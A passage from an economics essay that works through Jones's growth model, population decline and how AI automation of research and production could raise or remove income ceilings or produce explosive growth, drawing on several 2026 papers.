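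Jones's model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people never lose ideas. Michael Kremer noted that the people of Tasmania lost some of their technology over thousands of years of isolation, and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out entirely. Kremer thought such cases mattered little for the world as a whole. Jones replies that living standards in the model never fall, so future people may still be able to afford good ways of storing knowledge. But if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would eventually find too few new ideas to replace what it lost, and living standards would decline. Spears and Geruso (2023) add in *With a Whimper* that a small population could go extinct from a threat that a larger one would survive.

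Jones says that the paper is not a forecast and that fertility could change. Groups with many children might eventually make up most of the population. He cites ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group with 1 percent of the population grew by 2 percent a year while the rest shrank by 1 percent a year, it would be a majority after about 150 years. This assumes that the children stay in the group and keep having large families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are doubtful about religious societies as a whole, and expect even the very religious ones to sustain a fertility rate of only about 1.8. They accept that a change in the population's make-up could overturn their projections.

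Medical discoveries could also stop the decline. If they reduced the death rate to zero, the population would grow however few children people had. The last escape Jones mentions is automation and AI. The population would still shrink, but the amount of research would no longer depend on the number of people.

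## When AI can take the place of human researchers

In Jones's model, ideas depend on the amount of research, regardless of whether people or machines do it. Whether living standards still level off as the population shrinks depends on how much of the research machines can do and whether people are still needed to build the machines.

### Machines that replace researchers completely

The simplest assumption is that a machine can do everything a researcher does. Research effort is then a sum:

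R = humans + machines

If machines multiply faster than people, they soon do nearly all the research, and long-run income growth is γ times the growth rate of the machine population. With λ and σ at 1 and β at 3, if the machine population grows by 30 percent a year, income per person grows by 10 percent a year and doubles about every seven years. Whether the human population grows or shrinks by 1 percent a year makes little difference. Even if machines did only 1 percent as much research as people at the start, they would overtake people within about 18 years.

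Growth of 30 percent a year is slow by recent standards. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year.

A fixed number of machines is enough to remove the income ceiling, because it adds the same amount to A^β every year, just as a constant human population would. But the gain can be very slow. The following figures are calculated from Jones's equation and are not his own. They assume that β is 3, that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, and that ideas were growing by 1 percent a year before the machines arrived. If the machines do as much research as all of today's researchers, income doubles after about 155 years. If they do a tenth as much, it takes about 1,300 years.

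The economists Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé instead model AI as multiplying what human researchers achieve, without being able to replace them. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive in a one-time increase. In Jones's equation, research effort would still fall by 1 percent a year after that, along with the population, and the ceiling on income would rise from 1.59 to 3.14 times today's level. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep raising researchers' productivity at least as fast as their numbers fell.

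A model that simply adds human and machine researchers together probably makes replacement look too easy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency is like having more machine researchers, but even a larger number of them may be unable to do some of the work.

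### Machines that do a share of the research

Jones also has a version of the model in which machines do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest:

R = machines^α × people^(1−α)

A 1 percent increase in the number of machines now raises research effort by α percent. People still make all the goods, including the machines, and λ and σ are both 1.

Let g be the growth rate of ideas and n the growth rate of the population. Output is A times the number of people, so it grows at g + n. If the economy keeps a constant ratio of machines to output, the machines also grow at g + n. Research effort therefore grows at

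α(g + n) + (1 − α)n = n + αg

On a balanced growth path, research effort has to grow at β times g, so

βg = n + αg, and g = n/(β − α)

Automation speeds up growth because new ideas raise output, higher output includes more machines, and the machines find more ideas. This feedback partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so β − α replaces β.

With a β of 3, the feedback is weak. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating all research raises long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. The effect is larger with a β of 1.5, the value of Jones's benchmark if Ekerdt and Wu are right about the falling ability of researchers.

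| Share of research tasks automated (α) | Growth if population grows 1% a year, β = 3 | Growth if population grows 1% a year, β = 1.5 | Income ceiling if population shrinks 1% a year, β = 3 | Income ceiling if population shrinks 1% a year, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.67% | 1.59 times today | 1.84 times today |
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 1.0% | 1.65 times today | 2.00 times today |
| 1 | 0.50% | 2.0% | 1.73 times today | 2.25 times today |

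As α approaches β, the growth rate rises without limit. When the two are equal, the model becomes Romer's again, and a growing population makes growth accelerate forever. When α is larger than β, the equations give infinite income at a finite date. But α can't exceed 1, so growth can explode in this way only if β is 1 or less. Computer chips would meet that condition, with a β of about 0.2, but the whole economy would not, because its β is 3.

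The income ceilings in the table go a step beyond Jones's published results, but the algebra is short. Machines are a constant fraction of output, and output is A times the number of people. Research effort is therefore proportional to A^α times the number of people, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × people × A^(−(β − α))

This is the equation that produced the Empty Planet, with β − α in place of β. If ideas are growing at g today and the population shrinks at η,

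income ceiling = y₀ × (1 + (β − α) × g/η)^(1/(β − α))

With β at 3, α at 1 and both rates at 1 percent, this is the square root of 3, or 1.73 times today's income, compared with 1.59 without automation. Machines do all the research in this case, but people still have to make them, so the number of machines falls towards zero as the population does.

These figures assume that automation leaves today's growth rate at 1 percent. If full automation also immediately multiplied research effort by ten, the ceiling would be about 4.6 times today's income. When the population is shrinking, an α above β leads to an explosion only if the feedback outpaces the decline, which requires (α − β) × g to be greater than η.

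The ceiling disappears if machines can also make all the goods. Output is then proportional to A times the number of machines, and the number of people drops out of both equations. The number of machines grows as long as the economy builds new ones faster than old ones wear out. Suppose the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 percent to the stock each year, so the stock grows by 3 percent after wear. Growth accelerates however few people remain, because more machines find more ideas and better ideas make each machine more productive.

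### Tasks that machines can't do

Under the assumptions so far, enough machines could make up for any shortage of people, provided some people were left. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that tasks are weak links, meaning that all of them are essential and the scarcest one limits output however cheap the others become. The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is below 1 when tasks are weak links, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

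They begin with an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at all the cognitive work people do today. They value this work at a third of GDP. In their production function, output raised to a negative power, −(1 − θ)/θ, equals a weighted sum of the output of every task raised to the same negative power. A task with infinite output adds nothing to this sum. Tasks that account for a share s of GDP also account for a share s of the sum, so only 1 − s of it is left, and undoing the negative power gives

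new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(θ/(1 − θ))

When s is one third and θ is 0.3, infinite productivity in that third of the economy raises GDP by only 19 percent. (The March 2026 draft has 18 percent, but the formula gives 19, as does Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's latest essay.) The gain rises steeply with θ, to 50 percent when θ is 0.5, 238 percent when it is 0.75 and infinity when it is 1.

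The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks constant, although AI would free half of the workforce to do them. If all these workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy that automates gradually. Research uses ordinary goods and services, so automating production automates research too. They estimated the past pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They conclude that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement of automation "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap would fall to 0.1 percentage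 points a year.

If past patterns continue, growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060. Jones's slides for a Stanford talk in May 2026 update the March draft with slightly faster growth in both scenarios, reaching 2.6 percent by 2075 in the first and 13 percent by 2040 in the second. The computer scenario already overstates growth, since it starts in 2020 at 4.2 percent, about twice the American average.

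Both scenarios assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth in the model is

growth of income per person = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the total strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output. If past patterns continue, Φ is 0.95 and growth eventually climbs to 19 percent a year, although this takes far longer than a century. With a constant population, the same formula gives zero. A feedback just below 1 therefore makes population growth matter much more than it does in Jones's original model, and a shrinking population would still bring growth to an end. In the computer scenario Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

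Jones and Tonetti also model a case in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth rises for many decades and then falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their own tasks.

If the population is shrinking, a single research task that only people can do is enough to bring back the ceiling. Suppose that task is judging which results to trust. Total research effort then can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of people available to judge, however many machines do everything else. If that number falls by 1 percent a year, the upper limit on research effort falls at the same rate, and all future research adds up to a finite amount.

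The ceiling could still be well above today's income. Suppose the human task accounts for 5 percent of research costs, and every other research task becomes infinitely productive tomorrow. With θ at 0.3, research effort rises 3.6-fold, and the ceiling in Jones's equation is 2.3 times today's income instead of 1.59. If all the researchers replaced by AI switch to the human task and are equally good at it, research effort rises 72-fold and the ceiling is about 6 times today's income. People could also get better at the task as knowledge grows, but in Jones and Tonetti's model their productivity rises only with the square root of the stock of ideas. This has the same effect as lowering β from 3 to 2.5.

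In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy draws a similar lesson from a 2019 article by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if machines do all of it.

### How soon growth could accelerate

Economists and people who work on AI often disagree about growth even when they agree about what AI will be able to do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of this disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Similarly, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts and found that their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

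*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument for fast growth. It starts from the same semi-endogenous theory as Jones but gives software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy separate idea production functions. Better chips and software help researchers in every other field, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. In this model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector.

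That is far below the threshold in Jones's version, where a β of 3 rules out an explosion even if machines do all the research. Davidson and his co-authors get a lower threshold partly because they also automate the production of goods, and partly because ideas for better hardware have been much easier to find than ideas in other areas. They calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to cause explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

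Both results assume no weak links. The threshold calculation effectively sets θ at 1, so cheap machine work can always compensate for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and would make a fixed amount of automation lose its effect over time, but they reply that AI may take over new tasks quickly enough to make up for this. The six-year figure is therefore better read as showing how strong the feedback could be than as a forecast.

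*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, argues more directly for earlier automation. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones allows. The production function in Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce faster growth if that happened, so the dispute is about how long the last tasks will continue to need humans.

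Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that AI could make growth accelerate but expects weak links to delay the large gains. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones's slides also cite self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't raise American growth above 2 percent a year.

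This history is good evidence that a technology can improve enormously without raising the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do every task, because none of those earlier technologies could. Jones accepts this, and sums up his view by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

Even very rapid automation of office work might have little effect on the stock of ideas at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from producing goods and services more cheaply, and the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

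The number is small because research in the model still depends on physical tasks and because extra research adds to the stock of ideas slowly. If research effort stayed at its higher 2030 level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. The model also leaves out the possibility of new ideas improving AI, which is the main feedback in Davidson and his co-authors' work. Korinek and his colleagues therefore describe their estimate as a likely lower bound.

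### How much work AI already does

AI already does some research work. Jones and Tonetti give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AI companies also report that AI has sped up their own research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as an early version of the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. But faster research inside AI companies doesn't show that research elsewhere has sped up.

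AI still does little of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from figures for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of paid tasks and was used about 10 percent of the time on those tasks. Together, these figures imply that AI was used for about 1.4 percent of all paid work, far below the 13 percent at which growth becomes explosive in Davidson and his co-authors' model. Only about half of this use replaced workers, while the rest helped people do the work themselves.
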